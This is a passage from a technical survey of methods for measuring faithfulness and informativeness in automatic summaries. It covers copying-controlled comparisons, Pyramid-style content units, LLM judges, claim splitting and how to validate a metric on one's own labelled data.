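| Measure | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that copy little |
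|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC's data, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing would rank 50% of pairs correctly. Systems of similar quality are hard to rank, but that alone would push a metric towards 50%, not below it. FactCC and DAE, like density, rank the less faithful system higher in more than half of the pairs. The percentages come from few pairs, because the group contains only some of the 16 systems.

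The last row shows the researchers' attempted remedy. They trained a classifier on FactCC's synthetic examples and attached a second predictor that estimates a summary's density from the classifier's internal representation. Training adjusts the representation to make density harder to predict. The same classifier without the second predictor reached only 27.7% on the faithful systems, so the gain comes from the method and not from the newer language model underneath. Even so, 59.2% is not far above guessing.

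Length is also a factor in dialogue evaluation. On one dataset, USL-H, a trained metric of reply quality, had a correlation of 0.318 with human scores and 0.359 with reply length. A combination of length and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, agreed with human scores on that dataset better than any of the trained metrics did, although neither feature takes the conversation into account.

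### Comparing systems at the same level of copying

People also rate copied text as more faithful, so human evaluation doesn't remove the problem. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing each system with a control system that copies the same amount, and called the difference effective faithfulness.

To build the control, they used Gigaword, a dataset for generating a news article's headline from its first sentence. They sorted the training examples into four groups by the copying rate of the reference and trained the summariser BART on each group separately, without any technique to improve faithfulness. Three crowd workers then judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. The model that copied least, with a copying rate of 50.3%, scored 71.8% for faithfulness. The others scored 79.5% at a copying rate of 60.6%, 86.7% at 73.6%, and 89.2% at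 86.9%. Choosing different training examples was enough to raise faithfulness by 17 points.

These four points form a curve. In the table, the control column gives the curve's value at each system's copying rate, with straight lines between the points:

| System | Copying rate | Faithfulness | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
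| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| Training guided by DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation discards training examples to which the model assigns very low probability, and the DAE method trains only on words that DAE classifies as supported. Compared with ordinary BART, the usual baseline, Loss Truncation improves faithfulness by 3.8 points and the DAE method by 3.0, but neither does better than the control.

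Ladhak and colleagues conclude that such gains come mainly from extra copying. Their own curve doesn't quite support this, because the extra copying by Loss Truncation would account for only about 0.6 of its 3.8 points. The rest of the gain brings the system up to a level that a developer could also reach by choosing training examples with a suitable copying rate. With 200 articles, differences of one or two points could also be chance. On WikiHow, a dataset of how-to instructions, the DAE method did beat the control. (One of the paper's tables appears to have the WikiHow columns for copying and faithfulness the wrong way round.)

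The researchers' own selector takes the outputs of the four control models and, among those that a retrained FactCC passes, picks the one that copies least. When they used the crowd workers' verdicts in place of FactCC, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful with a copying rate of only 63.6%. The four outputs therefore usually included a headline that was both reworded and faithful, and the difficulty was recognising it.

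The trade-off also appears in dialogue systems that base their replies on a given text. *Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) found that better faithfulness scores tended to come with more copying, though not always.

### Copied sentences can still mislead

Even a summary made entirely of copied sentences can mislead readers. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) examined 1,600 such summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Two annotators read each summary and found at least one of five types of problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

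One article reports that most climbers who try to reach the top of Mount Everest fail, but that they leave their trash there. A sentence beginning "That's why" then says that a team from the Indian army plans to climb the mountain and collect the trash. One system copied the sentences about the failed climbs and the army but left out the one about the trash, so its summary says the army is going because most climbers fail. Another system copied parts of sentences, and its summary seemed to say that more than 200 climbers had died cleaning up trash, when they had died trying to climb the peak.

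| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A word such as "that" or "he" refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A word such as "that" or "he" has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| A false link between statements | 1.1% |
| A link such as "but" with nothing to connect to | 10.7% |
| Otherwise misleading, for instance through one-sided selection | 4.9% |

By the strict definition of faithfulness, only wrong references and false links count as errors, so at most 5% of the summaries are unfaithful. The others are confusing or slanted, and an entailment-based checker should pass them, though an editor would still want to know about them.

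Existing metrics correlated only weakly with the number of problems in a summary, with Pearson coefficients of 0.05 for DAE, 0.11 for FactCC, 0.17 for QuestEval and 0.37 for BERTScore precision. ExtEval, a metric introduced in the same study, reached 0.54. It checks for pronouns whose referent changes between article and summary, linking words without their context, and a difference in sentiment. It was right in 28 of the 32 cases where it reported a wrong reference, but it missed more than half of those the annotators had found.

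The two systems that did worst pick whatever text gives the highest ROUGE score against the reference. The best system took the first three sentences of each article, which usually belong together.

### Who decides what is important

A separate score for informativeness would expose the copied, shortened and trivial museum summaries, but somebody has to decide which points matter. In the Pyramid method, a group of people decides. Nenkova and Passonneau based the method, described in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), on the observation that no single best summary exists. It has several people summarise the same texts, splits the summaries into facts called content units, and weights each unit by the number of people who included it. In their example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused, so that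 unit has a weight of 4. Three gave 1991 as the year of the indictment, so the year has a weight of 3.

To score a new summary, an annotator finds its units, adds up their weights and divides by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach:

$$P=\frac{\text{sum of the weights of the summary's units}}{\text{highest possible sum for that number of units}}$$

Suppose there are two units of weight 4, four of weight 3 and several of lower weight. The best total for four units is 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with units of weight 4, 3, 3 and 1 has a total of 11 and scores 0.79. Six different choices of four units reach 14, so summaries with different content can score 1. The formula doesn't penalise brevity. A summary whose only unit has weight 4 also scores 1, so the method needs summaries of a fixed length, which was 100 words in the original study.

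The weights also depend on who wrote the summaries. One person's summary scored 0.76 against a pyramid built from three other people's summaries and 0.52 against one built from nine. Nenkova and Passonneau concluded that stable scores require at least five summaries, and few datasets have that many.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, use a single reference and make the annotators' task easier. They split the reference into atomic content units, each a single fact with just enough context to understand it, and crowd workers mark whether each unit appears in a summary. A summary's score is the share of units it contains. Annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers in SummEval.

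Since this score is a recall, longer summaries have an advantage, so the researchers multiply it by a penalty for exceeding the reference's length:

$$\tilde f=\exp\left(\min\left(0,\ \frac{1-|s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)\cdot\frac{\text{units present}}{\text{all units}}$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, and the researchers set $\alpha$ so that the scores no longer correlate with length. On CNN/DailyMail, the penalty nearly closed the gap between two systems. One system's summaries averaged 78 words and contained 44.5% of the units, and the other's averaged 56 words and contained 36.4%. After the penalty, they scored 34.9 and 34.1. Their ROUGE-1 F-scores were almost the same, 45.5 and 45.2, even though the first system wrote 40% more.

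### Raters without a reference

Instead of using a reference, evaluators can show people the article and ask how well a summary covers it. Liu and colleagues tried this with 12 systems, and also had workers rate the summaries without seeing the article. The two sets of ratings had a system-level correlation of 0.93, so seeing the article barely changed how workers ranked the systems. The ratings from workers who saw the article also had a correlation of 0.88 with length and −0.09 with the length-adjusted unit scores.

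The result of validating any informativeness metric depends on which human scores the researchers choose. ROUGE-1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.64 with the adjusted unit scores and −0.21 with the ratings based on the article. Lite3Pyramid, an automatic version of the Pyramid method, had correlations of 0.12 and 0.67 respectively. Neither set of human scores is simply the correct one, because unit scores reflect what one journalist chose to include and the ratings partly reflect a preference for longer texts. Liu and colleagues recommend first stating the quality to be measured, then collecting judgements of that quality alone.

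Automatic units work well enough for some purposes. Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, had an NLI model check whether a summary entails each unit and varied where the units came from. These are Pearson correlations with human Pyramid scores on PyrXSum, a set of very short news summaries:

| Source of the units | Ranking systems | Scoring single summaries |
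|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Reference split into sentences | 0.97 | 0.37 |

Splitting the reference into sentences is enough for ranking systems. Human units are clearly better for scoring single short summaries, although the NLI model was trained on human units, which favours them somewhat. On a dataset with summaries of several hundred words, plain sentences came close to human units even for single summaries (0.73 against 0.76). *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation* (2023) trains models on the atomic units of Liu and colleagues, including one that predicts the score without writing out units.

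### Readers with different purposes

All these methods fix one idea of importance before anyone reads the summary. Take the sentence "Tomás Leal will lead the roof repairs at the clock museum." Its recall depends on the reader:

| Reader | Points that matter | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper reader | closing, reopening, reason, architect | 2 of 4 |
| Visitor planning a trip | closing, reopening | 0 of 2 |
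| Reporter for an architecture magazine | reason, architect | 2 of 2 |

A metric that used the newspaper reader's list of content units would give the sentence 0.5, which is wrong for the other two readers. The same limit applies to QuestEval's weighter, which learned its priorities from news editors, and to PARENT's recall against the table, which weights every record equally. Content units are easier to adapt than a trained weighter, because an evaluator can write a new list for each kind of reader.

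### When a metric becomes the training target

Training a system to raise a metric puts all these weaknesses under pressure. Earlier experiments with PARENT as a reward had already produced high scores and unreadable text. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, tried to reduce the risk by using two metrics that make different mistakes:

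1. A model writes two similar summaries of each document, for instance its two most probable ones.
2. SummaC-Conv and SBERTScore, which measures how similar a summary's sentences are to the document's, each score both summaries.
3. A filter keeps the pair only if the two metrics agree on which summary is better. It discards between 27% and 37% of the pairs.
4. Direct preference optimisation, a training method, makes the model more likely to write the better summary of each pair and less likely to write the other.

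The researchers trained four models on XSum and on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, and evaluated them with AlignScore and FactCC, which had played no part in the training. These are some of the results, before and after:

| Model and dataset | AlignScore | ROUGE-L | Share of comparisons won against the untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 61.9 → 86.6 | 36.4 → 33.9 | 51.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2, XSum | 86.1 → 88.7 | 19.2 → 18.3 | 42.0% |
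| BART, TL;DR | 84.9 → 94.2 | 25.8 → 22.4 | 47.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2, TL;DR | 91.4 → 93.5 | 15.6 → 15.1 | 43.4% |

Agreement between metrics improved the signal. Training with only one metric sometimes lowered AlignScore. For BART on XSum, one metric gave at most 79.7 on the closest pairs of summaries, both metrics without the filter gave 78.5, and both with the filter gave 86.6.

The last column shows the drawback of this training. GPT-4o-mini compared summaries of 500 documents for overall quality, including informativeness, and preferred those from models without the training in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. ROUGE-L fell in all eight. When the researchers asked for reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail and that their own models had dropped details to lower the risk of an error. Ye and colleagues describe some of those details as unnecessary,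 but the same result would be expected if the models had learned to write shorter summaries.

It is also unclear how much of the gain in AlignScore reflects greater faithfulness. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv share weaknesses. For example, Ramprasad and Wallace found that both give higher scores to empty filler. Training on one could therefore raise the other without correcting any errors. ChatGPT did rate more summaries as error-free after training, which counts against that explanation. But people didn't rate the summaries, and none of the paper's main measures controls for copying.

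### Context that human writers add on purpose

A strict faithfulness score can also count good writing as an error. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five leading models from spring 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on Chinese novels, science news, groups of news articles, recorded talks and EU laws. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher on coherence. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

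The researchers also split the summaries into claims and checked these in two ways, against the source alone and against the source plus web pages. With the source alone, people beat the average of the five models by about 0.06 on four of the datasets. On science news, every model beat them:

| Summaries | Share of claims that the source supports |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.689 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.751 |
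| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.729 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.724 |

In this dataset, the source is a research paper and the human summary is a news article about it for the general public. Journalists explain terms and give background that the paper's authors took for granted. Suppose a journalist makes 20 claims, 14 from the paper and six that are true background. A model also makes 20, 15 from the paper and five invented. If the claims are checked against the paper alone, the journalist scores 0.70 and the model 0.75. If the check also uses outside evidence, the journalist scores 1.00 and the model still scores 0.75.

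Adding web evidence restored the human score on science news to about the level of the other datasets, which supports this explanation. However, the human summaries are published news articles, so a web search for their claims may return the same articles, or others based on them, which would raise the human scores. The claim that people add background deliberately while models invent it is also an inference from the scores.

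The size of the effect depends on the task. Four of the five prompts told the models to add nothing to the source, and on those the check against the source alone still ranked people first. The science news prompt invited explanations of technical terms. On such tasks, a score based only on the source penalises writers for following the instructions.

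## Language models as judges of faithfulness

A trained checker learns what counts as an error from its training data. A large language model used as a judge gets that definition from its prompt, so a user can tell it to reject anything that isn't in the article, or to accept true background information when judging a news story about a research paper. The user can ask it to give one rating, check the text claim by claim, or mark the wrong words, and can first show it labelled summaries of the same article.

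### One rating from a rubric

The simplest judge reads the article, the summary and a rubric, and returns a number. A short rubric for faithfulness might be:

> Compare the summary with the article. Use only the article, even if you know more about the subject.
>
> - 5: The article supports every statement.
> - 4: One minor detail lacks support.
> - 3: The main point is right, but an important detail is wrong or unsupported.
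> - 2: Several important statements are wrong or unsupported.
> - 1: The article contradicts the main point or never mentions it.

The Reis summary, which names the wrong person as leader of the repairs, gets a 3 if the judge thinks that name is important and a 4 if it doesn't. A model that is unsure may answer differently each time. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* avoids this by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to the five digits and rounding their weighted average:

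$$\text{score}=\text{round}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{5}s\cdot P(s)\right)$$

If the probabilities for scores 1 to 5 are 0.02, 0.08, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the average is 3.38 and the score is 3 on every run. A model that sampled a digit from these probabilities would return a 4 in 30% of runs.

The researchers used this method to rate SummEval's summaries with two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. They also trained probes, simple models that predict the experts' rating from a few dozen features of the judge's internal state just before it answers. The probes learned from 1,280 summaries. These are the agreements with the median expert rating on the other 320, as Krippendorff's alpha:

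| Quality | Gemma 3: score | Gemma 3: probe | Qwen 3.5: score | Qwen 3.5: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |

The probes did better in seven of the eight cases, so a judge's score can leave out information that the model has. The evidence is weaker for consistency and relevance, the two qualities that matter most here. On consistency, the probe did clearly better than the judge with Qwen but clearly worse with Gemma, and both gains on relevance are within the margin of error. The probes also learned from expert ratings, which the judges did not have. Fitting the judges' scores to the same ratings improved the scores, but the probes still did better.

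The negative fluency figures mean that the judges' scores differed from the experts' more than they would by chance. A judge that scored nearly every summary much lower than the experts did would produce such a figure. The researchers say that one line of their rubric may have contributed, because it required summaries to have no formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case.

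### Judges that contradict themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured how often a judge agrees with itself. Three open models labelled every test summary in the SummaC benchmark as consistent or inconsistent, three times each with the same prompt. The second column of the table gives each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is the usual standard. The others give balanced accuracy against the human labels:

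| Judge | Agreement with itself | One run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning sampling off makes a model choose its most probable answer every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that this hurts performance, but the loss is at most 0.7 points, which is within the typical difference between runs. It also rules out a majority vote over repeated runs, which gained 1 to 2.5 points for three times the computation.

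The same benchmark allows a rough comparison with older metrics. In Laban and colleagues' tests, FactCC averaged 62.8%, QuestEval 69.4% and SummaC-Conv 74.4%. Qwen3 beat all three without training on summaries or a separate threshold for each dataset, while Llama 3.1 did worse than FactCC. However, FactCC and SummaC-Conv always return the same score for the same input.

### Splitting the summary into claims

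A single rating doesn't show which statement is wrong. FActScore (2023) uses a language model to split a text into atomic facts, each stating one thing, and then checks each fact against evidence. The score is the share of facts that the evidence supports, which is the precision of the text's claims.

FActScore's designers used it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the evidence, so it measured factuality. It measures faithfulness if the source article is the evidence instead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* ran FActScore and three later methods, using GPT-5.4 for every step. One of the later methods drops claims irrelevant to the user's question and runs up to five rounds of web search on each remaining claim. Another extracts only verifiable claims.

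Take this summary of the museum article: "The clock museum in Lisbon, the capital of Portugal, will close in May for roof repairs. Ana Reis will lead the work, and the museum will reopen in October." *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which evaluates answers based on retrieved documents, gives its judge three labels: supported, contradicted and not enough information. With those labels, the procedure would run like this:

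| Claim | Evidence in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The clock museum is in Lisbon. | "The clock museum in Lisbon" | supported |
| Lisbon is the capital of Portugal. | none | not enough information |
| The clock museum will close in May. | "will close in May" | supported |
| The clock museum will close for roof repairs. | "for roof repairs" | supported |
| Ana Reis will lead the roof repairs. | "The architect Tomás Leal will lead the work" | contradicted |
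| The clock museum will reopen in October. | "the museum will reopen in October" | supported |

Four of the six claims have support, so the score is 0.67. With web pages as extra evidence, the claim about Portugal would also have support and the score would be 0.83. *EvoTrustRAG* fails a summary if any claim is unsupported, so this summary fails either way. The score also depends on how the model splits the summary into claims. If it kept "The clock museum in Lisbon will close in May for roof repairs" as one claim, there would be four claims, two of them supported, and the score would be 0.50.

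Splitting a text into claims that are too broad can hide errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found compound statements that passed verification because the evidence supported one part of them. Splitting too finely can remove the context needed to understand a claim. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to avoid both problems by storing simple claims as bare facts and attaching qualifiers to complicated ones.

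Methods also differ in how they word the split claims. *MaxIM* (2026), a method for summarising text in stages, prompts the model to replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) has the model copy the text word for word instead, because a model that rewrites a claim may silently correct it. Splitting seems to introduce few errors. When two researchers checked 410 split claims by hand for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), they found one that misstated the original text and 13 that were hard to understand without it.

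The larger problem is combining the verdicts on individual claims into one verdict on the summary. If a summary fails whenever one claim is rejected, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims will pass only about 60% of faithful summaries with ten claims each. Tamber and colleagues found that strong models judged better when they checked whole summaries than when they checked a list of claims. GPT-4o averaged 73.0% balanced accuracy over four datasets with the list of claims and 77.4% with the best of two prompts for whole summaries. The prompts differed in other ways too, so splitting summaries into claims may not explain the whole gap.

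Human labels may also match the share of supported claims better than they match the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues repeated their sentence test with smaller claims on two datasets. For every judge and dataset, the human label for a sentence correlated better with the average of its claim verdicts than with the lowest verdict.

### Do scores fall as errors accumulate?

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested both kinds of judge on answers with a known amount of factual error. They took 100 questions with reference answers from a set of Google searches. For each question, a language model paraphrased the reference answer and then altered more and more of its facts in four steps. In one example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes first to August 5 and then to 1781, and in the last version the colonies are escaping Spanish rule. A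 good metric's score should fall at each step, so its correlation with the amount of error should be close to −1.

Six open models that gave a single rating had Pearson correlations between −0.62 and −0.74. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit that splits the answer and the reference into claims and compares them in both directions, reached −0.87 with GPT-4o-mini. In a cheaper variant, an open model split the text and an NLI model checked the claims. The fairest comparison is between Llama 3.3 as a judge, which reached −0.74, and Llama 3.3 as the splitter, which reached −0.83.

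The test suits claim counting, because each step alters another portion of the facts and the claim score is the share of facts that are correct. A judge could reasonably give very low scores to both of the last two versions. The experiments date from 2025, none of the single-rating judges was a leading commercial model, and the judges compared each answer with a reference answer rather than a source. The experiments show that claim splitting gives a smoother scale, which helps measure how bad an output is, but they provide less evidence on whether it detects a single error in a summary.

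### Marking the wrong words

A judge can also return the exact words that lack support, with a reason for each. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, compared this approach with trained detectors on 6,461 outputs from summarisation, table description, question answering and other tasks, all with human marks. These are F1 scores for finding the marked words:

| Detector | All six tasks | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries |
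|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, trained on RAGTruth | 0.518 | 0.835 | 0.323 |
| LettuceDetect, trained on the same data | 0.482 | 0.695 | 0.307 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.387 |

The trained Llama model had the best average, but about 41% of the benchmark comes from RAGTruth, the dataset the model was trained on. On FaithBench, a set of difficult summaries by ten language models, it did worse than the prompted model. GPT-5-mini's scores varied least across tasks. Letting it reason before answering raised its average from 0.425 to 0.498.

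An F1 of about 0.5 partly reflects disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5-mini marked at least some of the words in 75% of the 10,066 passages that people had marked. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the passages it missed completely. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to the human labels and classed most of the rest as subtle errors, such as overgeneralisations and small unsupported details. Nobody checked its judgements, and a model from the same company may share GPT-5-mini's weaknesses.

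People are not much better at this task. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, reviewed 216 marks that six models had made in table descriptions and propaganda texts, without knowing which model had made each one. They judged 49.5% fully correct. Of 108 marks by crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test, 45% were correct.

### The hotel highlights

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short advertising lines that a language model writes from hotel descriptions. They ran two separate tests. In the first, 19 to 22 people judged each of 120 highlights, and the researchers correlated each metric with the share of people who saw an error:

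| Metric | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Entailment, newer model (ModernBERT) | 0.67 |
| Word overlap with the description | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 |
| BLEU | 0.51 |
| Similarity of sentence representations (LaBSE) | 0.12 |
| Entailment, older model (DeBERTa) | 0.08 |

Word overlap beat most of the more complex methods. Its 95% interval on the 120 highlights runs from about 0.51 to 0.73, so it is level with the best entailment model. It probably works because these errors introduce words that aren't in the source, as when a highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentions views across the Hudson River. Word overlap would do much worse on the Reis summary, whose wrong name comes from the article.

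Language models were used only in the second test, in which they and crowd workers marked errors in 496 highlights. GPT-4o marked 556 errors and Gemma 3 marked 178, while two sets of human annotators marked 320 and 315. The researchers report that o3-mini marked errors accurately but far too few of them. They conclude that no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, but their figures show this only for hotels with long descriptions. For short descriptions, the two sets of human annotators had an F1 of 0.106 with each other, while GPT-4o had 0.147 with one set and 0.104 with the other.

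The human marks are also a poor standard. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, though Gemma 3 and o3-mini both did, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half. The study is good evidence that models differ greatly in how readily they report errors. It doesn't show that word overlap beats a language model as a judge, because no test included both.

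### FaithJudge: examples from the same article

Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge gives the judge worked examples. Before it assesses a summary, it reads other summaries of the same article, along with the errors people marked in them, the relevant article passages and the labels. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so the judge could see nine while it assessed the tenth. These are balanced accuracies on FaithBench:

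| Judge | Best result without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |

HHEM, the best of the trained checkers, reached 66.7% when it checked claims one at a time. FaithJudge with o3-mini caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. A majority vote of several models did worse than o3-mini alone.

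FaithJudge's ranking of summarisers is also closer to the human annotators' ranking. Of the 45 pairs formed by ten models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the annotators, while Vectara's leaderboard, which uses HHEM, ordered 16 differently. The leaderboard, however, covers many more articles than the difficult ones in FaithBench.

The examples probably help because different summarisers make mistakes on the same passages, and the annotations direct the judge to those passages. FaithJudge is therefore suited to comparing many models on a fixed set of articles, but it can't check a summary of an article that nobody has annotated.

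### True additions

Judges have particular trouble with statements that are true but missing from the article. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose worst fault was an addition of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) made 1,336 test summaries, some by adding a short description to a name. For example, the article supports neither "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom", which is true, nor "Belfast, a city in America", which is false. Judges had to sort the summaries into correct ones, ones with true additions and ones with false additions. GPT-4o's F1 was 0.46, against 0.32 for guessing, and the true additions were the main obstacle. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the judge's own knowledge, which interferes with assessing what the article says. Letting GPT-4o look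 up evidence raised its score only to 0.50.

Newer models show a milder form of the same bias. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had nine models write sentences from lists of facts, some of which the researchers had falsified. The judge, Kimi K3, rated the sentences from 1 to 5. On a sample that people also rated, its ratings were 0.35 points higher than theirs when the facts were true and 0.16 points higher when they were false.

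### Results with newer models

Kochelka and colleagues also compared recent judges with human ratings of 540 outputs. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.78 for Claude Opus 5, 0.74 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.71 for Kimi K3 and 0.56 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On 108 further outputs, kappa hardly changed for the first three but fell to 0.35 for DeepSeek, although the researchers had tuned the prompt with DeepSeek. DeepSeek's scores would also have led them to a wrong conclusion, because those scores made falsified facts look more than three times as harmful to faithfulness as Kimi K3's scores did.

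*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three models on single claims from AI search answers. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with two annotators on 90% and 95% of claims, GPT-5.2 on 82% and 94%, and Grok 4.1 Fast on 80% and 90%. The samples contained equal numbers of claims that Gemini had accepted and rejected. If most claims in ordinary answers are sound, the samples underrepresent the claims Gemini accepts, including the errors it misses, so its real detection rate is probably lower than they suggest.

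Benchmark scores have not risen much with newer models. On claims from LLM-AggreFact, GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 73.8%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 in 2024. The two tests used different claims, and errors in the human labels may keep any judge from scoring much higher.

### Costs and shared faults

Language model judges cost less than people but are slower than trained checkers. In Kasner and colleagues' study, marking errors in 1,000 table descriptions cost $3.60 with o3-mini and about $500 with crowd workers. However, o3-mini took about 22 seconds per output, while FactCC checked thousands of documents a minute. Splitting outputs into claims and repeating runs multiply the cost. Kochelka and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people but couldn't afford to use it on their 102,492 outputs.

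Like FactCC, claim splitting and error marking miss omissions. A judge with a separate coverage rubric can catch them, as QuestEval's recall does. However, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed only moderately with SummEval's expert ratings of relevance, and Krippendorff's alpha among the experts was just 0.40.

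## Choosing a metric and checking it on your own data

Many metrics that did well on one collection of summaries did badly on another, so a published accuracy is a reason to try a metric but doesn't show how well it will work on new material. To find that out, users need hand labels for some of their own outputs. The number of labels they need depends on how they will use the scores.

A metric used to rank systems needs to agree with human judgments at the system level. It can give wrong verdicts on single summaries if these are equally common for every system. A metric used to screen outputs before publication needs to give correct verdicts on single outputs at one threshold. It has to catch enough errors and raise few enough false alarms that an editor can check every flagged output. Estimating an error rate is less demanding, because even a checker that makes many mistakes is useful if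 the user knows how often it makes each kind.

### What each family needs, catches and misses

| Family | Needs | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE, BLEU) | reference | content missing from the output but present in the reference | single wrong names; also penalises paraphrases |
| Classifier trained on corrupted sentences (FactCC) | source | swapped names and numbers, false negations | much invented content, errors between sentences, omissions |
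| Entailment checker (SummaC, MiniCheck, HHEM) | source | statements the source contradicts or doesn't mention | omissions; SummaC also rejects true sentences that combine distant facts |
| Question answering (QuestEval) | source, question and answer models | wrong or invented names and nouns, missing content | wrong verbs and prepositions; can't reliably locate the error |
| Table overlap (PARENT) | table and reference | words found in neither, omitted table values | values in the wrong field or row, wrong counts |
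| Record extraction | table and trained extractor | values attached to the wrong person or field | whatever the extractor doesn't recognise |
| LLM judge | source and rubric | most errors, and omissions if the rubric covers them | many plausible additions; verdicts can change between runs |

PARENT suits infoboxes better than tables that cover several people. Summaries of long reports need a checker that reads more than one sentence at a time. Oliva and colleagues recommend choosing metrics by task and using several that measure different things. They also cite evidence that word-overlap metrics are better at identifying poor systems than at distinguishing medium from good ones.

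Anyone using an LLM judge also chooses what to put in the prompt. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges the same claims with and without the source. Balanced accuracy was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it, so the judges performed similarly even though their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the prompt alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A judge that sees both may treat any difference from the reference as an error. Long sources can be shortened, since giving the judge only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of the recall. In the same study, a small entailment model matched the LLM judge at finding errors in text that stayed close to its source but scored only 52.2% on summaries that paraphrased it.

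### Labelling a sample and setting the threshold

The sample should be a random selection of real outputs, and the annotators shouldn't see the metric's scores. They should label each sentence and fail a summary if any sentence fails. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators miss errors when they label whole summaries. On one benchmark, five language models all flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had passed, and an annotator who reread some of the flagged sentences mostly agreed. Two people should label part of the sample independently, because a metric can't reliably match labels that people disagree on.

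The user then divides the articles into two halves, keeping all summaries of an article together, and sets the threshold on one half. Suppose that half has 200 summaries, 30 of them unfaithful, and the checker flags any summary that scores below the threshold:

| Threshold | Errors caught | False alarms | Catch rate minus false-alarm rate | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
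| 0.3 | 15 of 30 | 5 of 170 | 0.47 | 75% |
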